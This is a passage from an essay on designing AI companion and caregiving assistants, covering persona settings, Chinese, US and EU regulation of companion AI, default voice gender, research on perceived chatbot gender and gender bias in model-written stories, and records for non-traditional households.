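Users can then adjust the AI's authority, initiative, memory and availability within limits. For example, Tomasz can ask for four reminders but not forty. Users can have almost complete freedom to choose its name, voice, pronoun, warmth and directness.

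Fiction complicates this, because a jealous lover is an ordinary character in a novel and some adults will want to write one. A company could allow the character in a story that the user opens and closes, but keep it out of notifications. A message asking where users are when they're out with friends would carry the jealousy outside the story and interfere with their evening.

The woman who enjoys her companion's apologies is a harder case. The companion could apologise once for a real mistake and then say it doesn't think it has done anything else wrong, but that would spoil what she enjoys. On present evidence, this seems too much interference with an adult's use of a private app. It is easier to justify on a kitchen speaker, where children can hear how the machine responds to scolding.

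Companies remain responsible for the ready-made characters they offer. They can let a user write a submissive girlfriend without advertising one on the front page. When users publish characters for others, the app could show each character's settings beside its picture. The woman who didn't know the book might then have seen that her gentleman was set to have high authority and a jealous temper.

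### Roles that the law closes to some users

Some governments have also begun to set limits, and China has gone furthest in limiting roles. Its Interim Measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI that imitates a person's character and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and educational services that involve no such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A homework tutor is therefore outside the rules, but might come under them if it also comforted a child every night.

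Article 14 forbids companies to offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent to use other human-like services. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) explains that the more lenient draft of December 2025 would have allowed emotional companionship for minors with a guardian's explicit consent.

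For older people, by contrast, the final text drops the draft's ban on services that simulate a user's relatives or particular acquaintances (シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026, full text in Japanese translation). Under Article 15, companies should now guide older users towards healthy use, warn them prominently of risks and respond promptly to their questions and requests for help. Under these Measures, at least, a company may therefore offer Tomasz a simulated daughter, though it may not offer a 15-year-old a simulated aunt.

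Other rules still restrict what the simulated daughter can do. Article 8 forbids companies from pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Article 19 says the service must stop when a user asks to leave and must not prolong the conversation to keep them, so no persona may plead with Tomasz to stay. A separate draft on "digital humans" was open for comment until May. According to 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, it would add rules on using a dead person's likeness and on consent for the personal data behind a simulated person.

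There is a case for dropping the ban. A widower with a clear mind may find comfort in a simulation of his wife, as the woman in the interviews did in one of her grandmother. But a widower with dementia may believe that his wife is alive and on the phone. A rule based on age can't distinguish between these two men. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for defining vulnerability too simply and propose also considering a person's mental state. That would protect the second man without restricting the first, but a company would have to find out that the second man has dementia, which is itself an intrusion.

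The Measures treat caring roles differently from family roles. Article 6 encourages companies to expand into childcare and companionship for older people. With a parent's consent, Grace could probably remind a ten-year-old to brush her teeth, but she couldn't be the girl's virtual mother. It is less clear whether she could be "Auntie Grace", because Chinese children call many unrelated women "auntie" and the Measures don't define a virtual relative. A company could also remove the word "Mum" but keep everything that makes a child depend on the character. Regulators would then have to rely on the ban on fostering dependence, and it is much harder to prove that a company fostered dependence than that it used a label.

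The Measures don't regulate a persona's gender. Their fines are small, at up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large company is likely to worry more about being ordered to stop the service.

American laws mostly don't restrict the role a chatbot can play. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, and to say that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or suggesting that the minor engage in sexual conduct. CTILS's summary mentions no ban on any role, so a 15-year-old in California could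 apparently have a virtual mother or a non-sexual virtual boyfriend.

New York has a law on AI companions, and IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that various other states have passed laws on disclosure and user safety. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. It argues that the American approach lets users decide what form the relationship takes and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. China's final rules for minors fit this contrast even better than the draft did, but its rules for older users have moved closer to the American approach.

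The EU AI Act's duty to tell users that a companion isn't human applies from 2 August 2026, according to IAPP. This duty covers disclosure and leaves the choice of role open. That could change, since 段 and colleagues reported in April that members of the European Parliament were pushing to classify AI companions as "high-risk". Companies must also follow data protection law, under which Italy's regulator has fined Replika €5 million.

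Any rule for minors depends on knowing who is a minor. One Reddit user stopped using an app that asked for a face scan because they feared being hacked or identified. Another had relied on an app to manage their mental health and lost access because of their age. Some users wanted the apps to block sexual content but keep the comfort and creative writing. A company could do much of this by closing romantic roles to minors everywhere while letting them use a warm, non-sexual helper. A teenager whose age the company got wrong would then lose a virtual boyfriend but could still talk to the helper about a bad day at school.

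## Setting the voice, name and pronoun a new user meets

Tomasz can switch between Grace, Peter and Wren whenever he likes, but one of them has to greet him on the first morning, and many users will never hear any voice except the one they start with. The company could give everyone Grace, draw a voice at random, or ask each user to pick during set-up. It could also start everyone with Peter, because few people expect a man's voice from a helper that keeps track of medication, or with Wren, whose voice is gender-ambiguous.

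### Why the first voice tends to stay

Let *k* be the share of users who never change the voice, *d* the share who start with a female voice, and *p* the share of those who do choose that pick a female voice. The share of users who end up hearing a female voice is then:

*kd* + (1 − *k*)*p*

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users keep the voice they start with (*k* = 0.8) and 60% of the others pick a female voice (*p* = 0.6). If everyone starts with a female voice, *d* is 1 and the share of users with a female voice is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%. If the company randomly assigns a female or a male voice, *d* is 0.5 and the share is 52%. If the company asks everyone to choose, nobody keeps a default, so the share is *p*, or 60%.

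| Starting rule | Share hearing a female voice (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Female voice for everyone | 92% |
| Asking first | 60% |
| Random assignment | 52% |
| Male voice for everyone | 12% |
| Gender-ambiguous voice for everyone | 12%, plus those who hear the ambiguous voice as female |

With a female default, 92% of users would thus have a woman's voice, though only 60% prefer one. A company that looked only at its usage figures could easily conclude that nearly all its customers want a woman's voice.

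*Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (2026) provides a recent figure for *p*: 53.8% of participants preferred a female voice for an in-car assistant, 30.0% a male voice and 16.2% a robotic one. With *p* at 0.538, 91% of users would end up with a female voice under a female default, 51% under random assignment and 54% if asked first. The result depends more on *k* than on *p*. If only half of users kept the default, a female default would give 80% with the original *p*.

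Some people keep a default because they don't know they can change it, some because they don't care, and others may take it as the maker's recommendation. Android Central's *Hear the rainbow* said that "Red", Google Assistant's original female-sounding voice, was its most widely used. The article explained that Red was the default and featured in the adverts and demonstration videos. Some newer or niche functions also switched back to Red when they didn't support the voice a user had chosen.

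The adverts point to a weakness in the formula, which holds *p* fixed. People who have heard Red everywhere for years may pick Red when asked, so the current default can raise *p* over time.

### A female voice for everyone

The case for a female default rests on preference and trust. *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* (Blakemore, 2024) reports that a Microsoft spokeswoman said in 2017 that "a female voice was the stronger choice" for a helpful, supportive and trustworthy assistant. It also cites a 2020 survey in which most women and most men wanted a female voice on their smart speaker. Goodman and Mayhorn found that people trusted feminine voices more when health was at stake, which is the best argument for giving Grace to Tomasz. A single default is also the cheapest rule, because the company can record, test and advertise just one voice.

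But if the driving study is any guide, nearly half of users would prefer something other than the default, and most of them would never get it. Trust also carries a risk, because people will find a mistake about medicines more convincing from a voice they trust on the subject. A female default on a product that reminds, comforts and checks up on people is also a clear example of a gendered caregiving default.

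### A random draw

In September 2019, Google tried assigning voices to new Assistant users at random. Ward (2019), in *New voices for your Google Assistant in nine countries*, announced a second voice for seven languages and for British and Indian English. New users in those countries had an even chance of starting with "red" or "orange". The settings page labelled voices by colour, not as "male" or "female". Google later said that its Nest speakers also assigned voices at random, and that red was traditionally female-sounding and orange traditionally male-sounding.

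The draw doesn't seem to have included every user. In 2021, The Independent's *Apple stop using ‘female’ or ‘male’ voice by default* reported that Google still chose a female voice for its users. The rule may have differed by device or country.

Random assignment also lets a company measure *k* and *p*. Suppose 12% of the people who start with the male voice switch to the female one, and 8% of those who start with the female voice switch to the male one. The first figure is (1 − *k*)*p* and the second is (1 − *k*)(1 − *p*). They add up to 1 − *k*, so 20% of users are willing to choose, and 12 in 20 of those prefer the female voice, which makes *p* 0.6. This method assumes that people's preferences don't depend on the voice they started with, but it is far better than inferring preferences from a single default.

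Google has therefore been able to estimate both numbers since 2019. In the announcement, Ward gives no figures and says only that many people are surprised to find they don't always stay with their old voice.

Choosing a voice by coin toss ignores the user's needs. Tomasz might find one voice much easier to hear than another, and he would not be told that he got the harder one by chance. An even split of voices also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. If the orange voice gives exact figures and the red voice says "a few", as in the scripts West and colleagues described, the company is still giving users a stereotype, only at random.

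### Asking before the first conversation

When Apple (2021) began asking new users to pick Siri's voice, it announced that Siri "no longer has a default voice". TechRadar's *iOS 14.5 gets rid of Siri's default voice* reports that neither a male nor a female option was pre-selected. American English had four voices, two male and two female, according to The Conversation. The change also ended the male default in countries that had one.

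Apple ran the best-known test of asking users to choose instead of setting a default, but it announced the change before anyone had chosen and seems to have published no figures in the five years since.

Asking users which voice they want respects their preferences, and West and colleagues recommended it. It also reproduces the preferences people already have, and some may want a woman's voice because they associate women with assistance. The Conversation published an article on how meaningful Apple's change was, citing the sociologists Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, who argue that voice assistants exist to do "wifework", the domestic duties that traditionally fell to wives. On that view, a different voice doesn't change the assistant's role. This is a fair criticism of treating the voice as the whole problem, but it isn't a reason to choose the voice for users.

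Listing the voices in a fixed order can also undo the benefit of asking, because the order acts partly as a default even when no option is ticked. Suppose half of new users tap the first voice on the list to finish set-up quickly, and 60% of the rest choose a female one. If a female voice always comes first, 80% of users end up with one. If the list has one female and one male voice in random order, 55% do.

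Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, raise a different objection, that offering a choice of voice alone risks becoming "a referendum on gender". They describe a team that built an AI facilitator for live events and gave it a male voice. A faculty member asked whether the team could offer a female voice too. Brennan and Cheong worried that if the two facilitators behaved identically and differed only in voice, users could decide only which gender they preferred to hear in that role.

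They proposed making any second facilitator a distinct character with a deliberately specified personality, so that people would choose between ways of behaving. They also warned that if the team makes the female character warmer or more deferential, it builds the stereotype into her personality. She might also be less reliable, because research they cite found that training models to be warmer can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

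If a helper has adjustable settings, the company can take a simpler approach and ask Tomasz how he wants to be reminded, and how bluntly, before playing him the voices. By then he has already chosen the behaviour, so he can pick the voice he likes listening to. Some people will still choose by gender. This does little harm to others when the helper is private, whereas an event organiser chooses for a whole audience.

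### Peter as the default

The argument for a counter-stereotypical default is that it reaches people who would never choose it. In the illustrative figures, only 12% of users would hear a female voice, and the rest would hear a male voice in a caring role. Children gave less stereotyped answers about jobs after watching a short film of robots that went against gender stereotypes, so a male-sounding nursery helper might also reduce stereotyping.

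The task may weaken the effect. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites earlier research in which people heard male voices as less masculine, and female voices as less feminine, when the voices described products associated with the other gender. Peter may therefore sound a little less like a man when soothing a baby. The article also cites a study in which children raised the pitch of their voices when asked to speak like a nurse and lowered it to speak like a builder. This suggests that children already have gendered expectations of how a nurse sounds, which a persona like Peter could contradict.

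A male default still gives everyone the same gendered voice. If every company adopted it, women's voices would largely disappear from a job that women mostly do. Some users may also find the voice odd and change it, which would lower *k* and bring the female share back up. Tomasz signed up for help with his blood pressure. If a company also wants to use the voice in his kitchen to change social attitudes, it should at least tell him. A male default is easier to defend in a children's programme that parents choose for that purpose.

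### Does anyone hear a neutral voice?

Some listeners still hear a gender in a voice designed to avoid the choice between male and female. The best-known example of a gender-ambiguous voice is Q, a prototype from 2019. Mooshammer and Etzrodt report, from a press interview with two of its producers, that half of 4,500 listeners rated Q as ambiguous on a five-point scale, while the rest split equally between hearing it as male and as female.

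Mooshammer and Etzrodt, at the Technical University of Dresden, ran a more careful test. They altered the pitch and resonances of one synthetic German voice to make male, female and ambiguous versions. They called the assistant Kim, a name German speakers give to both boys and girls. Each of the 343 participants heard one version of Kim state a fact about aeroplanes (chosen as a male topic), penguins (neutral) or love (female). They then rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), where 3 meant "neither" or "I cannot judge".

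The 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice gave it an average rating of 2.82, very close to the middle of the scale. But only 20% chose the midpoint, while 46% placed the voice on the male side and 34% on the female side. Only about a quarter chose either end of the scale, compared with about 90% for the clearly gendered voices.

This disagreement doesn't show in the average, because most listeners heard a slight gender and their differences cancelled out. An ambiguous default therefore works rather like assigning a gender at random, except that the result depends on how each listener hears the voice. If 80% of users kept it and the rest chose between a male and a female voice as before, about 39% of all users would hear a female voice, 45% a male one and 16% neither.

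In a caring product, people may hear an ambiguous voice as female more often than male. People who considered the topic feminine rated the voice about two points further towards female than those who considered it masculine. If the topic caused that difference, Wren's frequent talk about tablets and feelings will make it sound more like a woman. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the assigned topic had no detectable effect. Participants also judged the topic's gender after hearing the voice, so some may have called the topic feminine because the voice sounded female to them. Listeners' own gender and their views on who should do which household tasks made no detectable difference. The sample was young and well educated, with an average age of 30, so the results may not apply to someone like Tomasz.

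Other experiments found that most people assign a gender to a neutral or ambiguous voice. Blakemore describes a Swiss study in which participants consistently did so even when they could say they were undecided. In a study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, 50 people heard the robot Pepper speak in an ambiguous voice, and 64% called it male while 30% said it was neither male nor female.

Trust is a bigger obstacle. *Trust in gendered voice assistants*, published in November 2025 and apparently based on the same Dresden experiment, found that people who heard the ambiguous voice as ambiguous rated it worse than the gendered voices on several aspects of trust. Even people who assigned it a gender didn't automatically trust it as they would a clearly male or female voice. The suggested explanation is "disfluency", meaning that people are warier of something they find hard to categorise. Listeners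 found the clearly male voice particularly secure and the clearly female voice more competent, which doesn't match the usual stereotypes.

The participants listened for about half a minute in May and June 2020, when few people had heard such a voice. Distrust of an unfamiliar voice may fade after a month of pill reminders, but nobody seems to have tested that. A company that makes Wren the default for people who rely on it for medicine reminders is therefore taking a risk with their health. Offering Wren as an option carries much less risk. Apple offers a gender-neutral Siri voice, recorded by a member of the LGBTQ+ community, but Blakemore notes that it isn't the default.

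A plainly synthetic voice also avoids sounding like a woman or a man, and has the advantage of reminding people that they are talking to a machine. About one in six participants in the driving study preferred a robotic voice. Mahmood and Huang's participants rated the ambiguous voice as more robotic than either the feminine or the masculine one, so ambiguous voices may already sound partly robotic. A robotic voice may be unwelcome in a companion that comforts people. Removing gender also does not guarantee better treatment, since people exploited bots labelled as having no gender about as often as female-labelled ones.

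### Chatbots, names and pronouns

A text chatbot should be easier to make neutral than a spoken one because it has no pitch. *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (Wong and Kim, 2023) reports five studies with 1,552 people, in which the gender participants assigned to ChatGPT depended heavily on how the question was asked. When participants watched a clip of ChatGPT at work and had to choose between male and female, 75% said male. When another group could also answer "neutral", 93% did, 7% said male and nobody said female.

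Wong and Kim also asked people to give ChatGPT a human first name. Of the names that participants classed as male or female, 81% were male in one study and 85% in another. "Chad" was the most popular, but the names still leaned male after the researchers removed every name beginning with "Ch". So most people will say that ChatGPT has no gender when given the option, but they lean towards male when they have to imagine it as a person. Designers who only ask users directly about an assistant's gender will miss this tendency.

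People saw ChatGPT as slightly female, rather than slightly male, when it did something caring. In the last study, 300 people watched it either summarise an article or give emotional support "as if it were a therapist". On an eight-point scale, the average rating was 4.13 for summarising and 4.83 for emotional support. Both were close to the middle, and the difference was 0.56 standard deviations. The paper's description of the scale reverses the ends relative to its results, but its conclusion is clear that emotional support made ChatGPT seem more female.

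These studies used short clips of an early ChatGPT. The newer experiment by Fadaei and colleagues, in which people chatted with 2026 models, suggests that how masculine or feminine a model seems still depends on both the topic and the reader. Models told to be masculine seemed less masculine in conversations about relationships than in conversations about sport. Women rated models told to be neither masculine nor feminine as slightly more masculine than men did. One participant rated a model told to be very feminine as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of the men in their family.

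A company can leave gender out of a chatbot's instructions, but it can't control how users will perceive the result. The same chatbot may seem slightly male when it explains a boiler and slightly female when it consoles someone. This is a mild problem, because a little disagreement among users about a chatbot's gender is much less of a gendered default than giving it a woman's name, a woman's picture and a habit of saying "sweetie".

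Names and pronouns can outweigh a neutral setting elsewhere. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) found that up to 76.5% of users referred to Alexa as "her", and over 81% did so for Siri. They conclude that people tend to see the assistants as female regardless of their names, their branding or the availability of a male-sounding voice. An unused option evidently does little to change how people see a product. Perceptions do vary, though, and Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2022 study in which 20% of participants explicitly described Alexa as neutral or as something other than male, female or neutral.

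An assistant can say "I" in English without revealing a gender. Japanese has several words for "I", and some suggest a male or female speaker. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) reports that changing only this word changed the gender people perceived in ChatGPT. The pronoun *watashi* (私) was supposed to be gender-neutral, but people found it somewhat feminine, perhaps because ChatGPT is so polite. A company that translates Wren into Japanese therefore has to retest its neutrality, starting with the word for "I".

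### The missing female animals

Neutrality can also go wrong in what a model writes. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal says "I must go to the river", or to a farm, kitchen or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and nothing in the prompt indicated its gender. The researchers used software to find the pronouns that referred to the animal in the 23,800 short stories they collected.

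In 57.2% of the stories, the model called the animal "it" or used no pronoun. The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2% (513 stories). For comparison, about 1,300 people had earlier completed almost the same story, set at the river. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
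| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | under 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases, and have "basically erased female animal characters" in doing so. She adds that researchers can only examine these mostly proprietary models from the outside.

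The river stories give the fairest comparison with people. In them, the models made 31.6% of animals male and 2.8% female. Compared with people's stories, neutral animals had replaced about a fifth of the male animals and about four fifths of the female ones.

But the table doesn't show that neutrality causes the loss. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, and when it gave an animal a gender, it chose female almost as often as people did. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and Mistral Medium was very neutral, yet both had almost no female animals. How often a model uses "it" is a poor guide to how many of its gendered animals will be female, so a developer has to count those separately. The people in the comparison were readers of an online magazine, and the stories were all in English.

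The result also doesn't transfer directly to voices, because it concerns characters in fiction. Caring assistants have had too many female voices, so replacing some with neutral ones would reduce the excess. It would be harmful, though, if companies neutralised only the female voices. If a bank kept its deep-voiced adviser while every home helper lost its woman's voice, women would be heard less overall and men would be heard no more often in care.

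When a home assistant tells bedtime stories, the company's code can pick "she", "he" or "they" at random for the hero before the model starts writing, and the child can ask for something else. The company shouldn't leave the hero's gender to the model or tell the model to be neutral. Finkley and colleagues likewise call for methods that spread gender more evenly across characters instead of suppressing it.

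### Tomasz's first morning

For a helper like Tomasz's, asking the user first seems the best rule, with a random draw for people who don't want to choose. Asking lets him pick a voice he can hear and doesn't mind, and the draw means he won't automatically get Grace if he has no preference. For a shared speaker that nobody sets up carefully, the draw alone might work better.

After Tomasz chooses how he wants to be reminded, the set-up screen could play "Have you taken this morning's tablet?" in all three voices, in random order, with no gender labels or adjectives. No voice is pre-selected, and a "no preference" button picks one at random. The product has one name that suits any voice, and Tomasz can change that name. The company refers to the product as "it" in its own texts. If his son sets the helper up, the choice of voice should wait until Tomasz is in the room.

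Two weeks later, the helper can offer, once, to play the voices again. By then Tomasz knows what it is like to live with one, and the offer reaches people who would never have found the menu. Seven years after Google's first draw, designers still have to make up the value of *k*, so the company should publish how many users switch, and from which voice to which.

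## Fitting the system to different households

Tomasz lives alone, so he can answer the set-up questions for himself. In a home with several people, whoever installs the assistant answers for everyone, and the questions are written with a particular kind of family in mind. A form with one box for "Mum" and one for "Dad" has no place for a grandfather, and an account for two adults leaves out the aunt who collects the child from school. If school messages go to the person who created the account, that person becomes responsible for remembering the packed lunch.

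### What the big family accounts allow

Amazon, Apple and Google let relatives share subscriptions, purchases and controls over children's devices. The rules below come from Amazon's and Google's help pages and from Apple's *How to set up Family Sharing on your iPhone or iPad* and *Family Sharing*.

| | Amazon Family | Apple Family Sharing | Google family group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 2 adults, 4 teens and 4 children | 6 people | 6 people |
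| **In charge** | One organizer | One organizer | One family manager |
| **Where members live** | At one address, to share Prime benefits | In one home country | In one Google Play country |
| **Changing groups** | 12-month wait before joining a different one | One group at a time, one switch a year | One group at a time, one change every 12 months |

None of the three companies requires a mother and a father. Apple and Google limit the total number of people rather than the number of adults, so two mothers, their child and a donor would fit. Amazon's limit of two adults would exclude the donor, or an aunt who helps two grandparents. Yet Amazon lets up to five additional adults share photo storage, which suggests that the two-adult limit is commercial rather than technical.

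Family groups suit separated parents worst. A child can belong to only one Apple or Google family group at a time, so the other parent has to join a group run by an ex-partner or go without. These rules are presumably meant to stop friends from sharing a subscription, but if a caring assistant is built on the same account, they will also determine who can see a child's asthma plan.

### The homes that assistants enter

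The Office for National Statistics estimated that there were 29.0 million households in the UK in 2025. Couples with dependent children made up a little over a fifth of them, calculated from the same figures. In 29.5% of households someone lived alone, and about half of those people were 65 or over, like Tomasz. An assistant for Tomasz may therefore need to include a son in another town, whom an account tied to one address would leave out.

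Married couples headed 47% of U.S. households in 2025, down from 66% fifty years earlier, according to *Census Bureau Releases New Estimates on America’s Families and Living Arrangements* (2025). About 37% of those couples had children under 18 at home, or roughly 17% of all households. Including unmarried couples with children would raise that share somewhat.

*Children's Family Structure, 2025* (Applegate, 2026) reports that 65% of American children lived with two biological or adoptive parents, 21% with a single parent and 10% in a stepfamily. Of the children with a single parent, 86% lived with their mother. Designers are tempted to default to "Remind Mum" because it is a good guess on average, but it is wrong for the roughly 250,000 lone fathers with dependent children in the UK alone.

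A team that copies its list of family types from official tables will also copy the gaps in them. Applegate left out children with same-sex parents because the survey had too few. The Office for National Statistics counts a child of separated parents only in the home of the parent the child lives with, even if the child spends half the month elsewhere. A census question about second addresses gives a better idea of these families. The Office for National Statistics found that in 2021, 1.1 million people in England and Wales stayed at another parent's or guardian's address for more than 30 days a year. The number had risen 42% since 2011, and just over half of these people were under 16.

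### Who already does the work

Households have usually divided up care before they start using an assistant, often without discussing it. In a survey of 3,000 American parents, mothers did most of the daily thinking about the family's wellbeing, while fathers did more of the occasional thinking about maintenance and money. Noticing that a child's shoes are too small is daily work, while renewing the car insurance is occasional. A family assistant handles mostly daily tasks, so mothers already do much of the work it handles.

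Parenting apps show the same imbalance. *The Digital Second Shift* (Cai, Dong and Xie, 2025) used more than 6,000 observations from 2022 and 2023 to analyse who used apps in China. Women made up nearly two thirds of parenting-app users, a share 17 percentage points higher than for other apps. In several categories for the first stages of childhood, their share was over 80%.

Suppose nearly two thirds of the people who set up a parenting app are women, the same share as among its users. If the app sends reminders to whoever set it up, women will receive nearly two thirds of them, even without a rule that assigns reminders to mothers.

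The women's share was highest in cities where women had more education and income, and lower where inequality was greater. Cai and colleagues conclude that well-off mothers choose this intensive kind of parenting. But their data broke down each app's users by gender and by city separately, not by gender within each city, so the pattern depends on where an app's users are concentrated. The data also can't show whether a particular mother chose the work or her husband left it to her.

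The parent who follows a caregiving assistant's prompts may not be the one who chose its settings. *Home Maintainer, Guardian or Companion?* (Martens, Vanden Abeele and De Wolf, 2025) reviews research in which husbands and fathers often managed a home's smart devices, while families still saw bringing up children as the mother's job.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education*, studied one task, helping young children with homework. They interviewed 12 mothers and 6 fathers in China, each from a different household. The mother was the main supervisor in ten homes, both parents in five and the father in three. The researchers chose parents who found homework difficult and already used AI, so these numbers don't describe Chinese families in general.

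The interviews are more useful for showing how a division of labour becomes fixed. One father thought that his wife's time with the child cost the family less because she earned less than he did. Other families excused the father from the job, saying he was too impatient, but expected the mother to be patient however she felt. Some couples divided the school subjects, so that the father took maths and the mother took Chinese. Wang and colleagues describe many fathers as "optional helpers". They found that one parent's temporary fix, such as taking over after a row, tended to become that parent's permanent duty.

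Children also influenced which parent helped them. One boy avoided asking his father because he found his explanations confusing, and another boy's father handed over to the mother whenever his son couldn't follow him. So a record of who helps with what has to be easy to change, and the child should have a say in it.

### Serving the arrangement or changing it

A company could serve whatever arrangement a family already has, since it knows very little about why one parent does more. One husband in Wang and colleagues' study was away for three or four months at a time, and reminding him of his turn to check the spelling would be pointless. A mother who had stayed at home said the arrangement made sense to her because her husband worked so hard. An app that told her she was wrong would be presumptuous, and she would probably delete it.

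The case for nudging families towards sharing care is that a product affects how they divide it anyway. For example, sending every reminder to the mother makes it easier for the father to stay uninformed. Some users also want AI to encourage sharing. One mother wished that it would tell men, "Your wife has put in a lot," and suggest what they could take over. And someone who says she has got used to doing everything may have stopped expecting anything else.

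Wang and colleagues oppose letting AI judge fairness because couples have no agreed standard for it and a score would favour the work that is easiest to count. They also warn against turning the home into a place of audit. Yet they suggest that AI could capture tense moments between parents and children, and they mention existing tools that detect emotions and tiny facial expressions. They ask designers to collect as little data as possible, but using a camera to check a mother's face for impatience would still be an audit.

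People who hold either position can mistakenly assume that shared care means equal care. For *Who Guides Whom?*, Biswas, Tuhin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 38 adults from Muslim families in Bangladesh between May and August 2026. Nearly half were aged 18 to 24. The families divided guidance and protection among several people, but often unequally. Older relatives tended to have authority over religion and family matters, and younger ones over phones, scams and AI. One father rang his daughter when a caller asked for his bank details and promised a refund on his pilgrimage, and she recognised the fraud.

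Families also decided what role AI should play in their lives. One mother worried that her children would become emotionally dependent on it, so she set it to challenge them and to sound professional rather than friendly. Another asked ChatGPT about almost everything, including her son's inattention at school, and followed its advice to spend more time telling him stories. The first mother is a single case, but she chose the AI's emotional role deliberately, and a company that insisted on making it a warm companion would have overruled her.

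The plural caregiving model can therefore fit a family with a hierarchy, but that doesn't mean the assistant should accept the account of whoever is at the top. One mother in the study recalled that her daughters "were free to go anywhere" as long as they said where. Her youngest daughter recalled that her parents had kept her out of sport in case the sun darkened her skin and spoiled her chances of marriage, while the boys played. Another family restricted only the middle child's phone, because she was a girl, and she protested loudly.

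Biswas and colleagues suggest recording the reason for each limit, what it covers and when the family should reconsider it. A parent could then restrict one child's evening use for three months because of lost sleep, and the child could read the reason. The product doesn't need a setting for "girls". A parent can still treat a daughter more strictly than a son, but has to do it openly and set each child's limits separately.

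On balance, an assistant should follow the arrangement that each adult in the household has accepted, start with no gendered assumptions in its records, and raise the arrangement for review when it changes. This is a weak nudge and won't help a woman who agrees because she has no real choice, but an assistant that tried to fix her marriage could easily make things worse for her.

### Building a household record

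The assistant needs a household record, a structured list of who is in the family and who does what, kept separate from its conversations. Zhou (2026), in *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services*, similarly separates a home's state, such as its rooms, devices and preferences, from the memory of past conversations. In the designs Zhou recommends, a language model may propose an action, but ordinary code checks it before anything happens. Reminders can use the same division. The model can work out that someone needs to pack a swimming bag, and the code can look up whose job that is, so that the model doesn't fill the gap by defaulting to the mother.

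The record starts with a list of people, each with a name and contact details. A person can belong to two households or live outside both. The assistant doesn't need anyone's gender to send a reminder. Adults join only by accepting an invitation, and they see what the record contains about them.

The record also stores the names each pair of people use for each other, because a name like "Mum" describes a relationship. When Leo says "Mum" he means Priya, and when Priya says it she means her own mother. A contact list with a single "Mum" entry will confuse the two.

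Each task needs someone to notice it, someone to do it and someone to step in if that person can't. For a child's inhaler, one adult might watch the supply while another collects refills from the pharmacy. If the record lists only the collecting, it leaves out the work of watching the supply.

Permission to decide is separate from doing the work. Biswas and colleagues distinguish between advising, assisting, verifying and deciding, and would give each its own permissions. A daughter could verify a suspicious message for her father without getting access to his other messages, and a babysitter could see a child's allergies but not edit them.

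Tasks also need dates. For parents who alternate weeks, the code can count the days *n* since a Friday on which the first parent's week began, and calculate

*w* = ⌊*n* / 7⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The child is with the first parent when *w* is even and the second when it is odd, unless the parents have entered a swap. The obvious shortcut, giving one parent the odd-numbered weeks of the year, fails this winter. By the international standard, 2026 has 53 weeks, and week 1 of 2027 follows week 53, so the same parent would get two weeks running.

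Each entry has a list of people who can see it. A new entry about one adult should start out visible only to that adult. Information that keeps a child safe, such as an allergy or the time of the last dose of medicine, should start out visible to everyone currently looking after the child.

This is a lot to ask on the first day. The assistant can begin with one task, ask who should get the reminder and who else should know, and fill in the rest as it comes up.

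### Three homes without a single "Mum"

Maya is eight and spends alternate weeks with each of her parents, Nina and Owen. Leo is five and lives with his two mothers, Priya and Hannah. Their donor, Daniel, visits on Sundays. Ella is nine and lives with her grandfather, Joe. Her aunt Carla helps to bring her up. Their records might look like this.

| | Maya | Leo | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names the child uses** | Mum (Nina), Dad (Owen) | Mum (Priya), Mama (Hannah), Dan (Daniel) | Grandad (Joe), Auntie Carla, Mum (lives elsewhere) |
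| **Packing the PE kit** | Whoever has Maya the night before | Hannah, then Priya | Joe, then Carla |
| **Medical decisions** | Nina and Owen together | Priya and Hannah together | Joe for everyday matters; whoever has legal authority for the rest |
| **When** | Weeks change on Friday | Daniel visits on Sunday afternoons | Carla has Ella when Joe is at the hospital |
| **Private** | Each parent's own calendar | How Leo was conceived | Why Ella lives with Joe |

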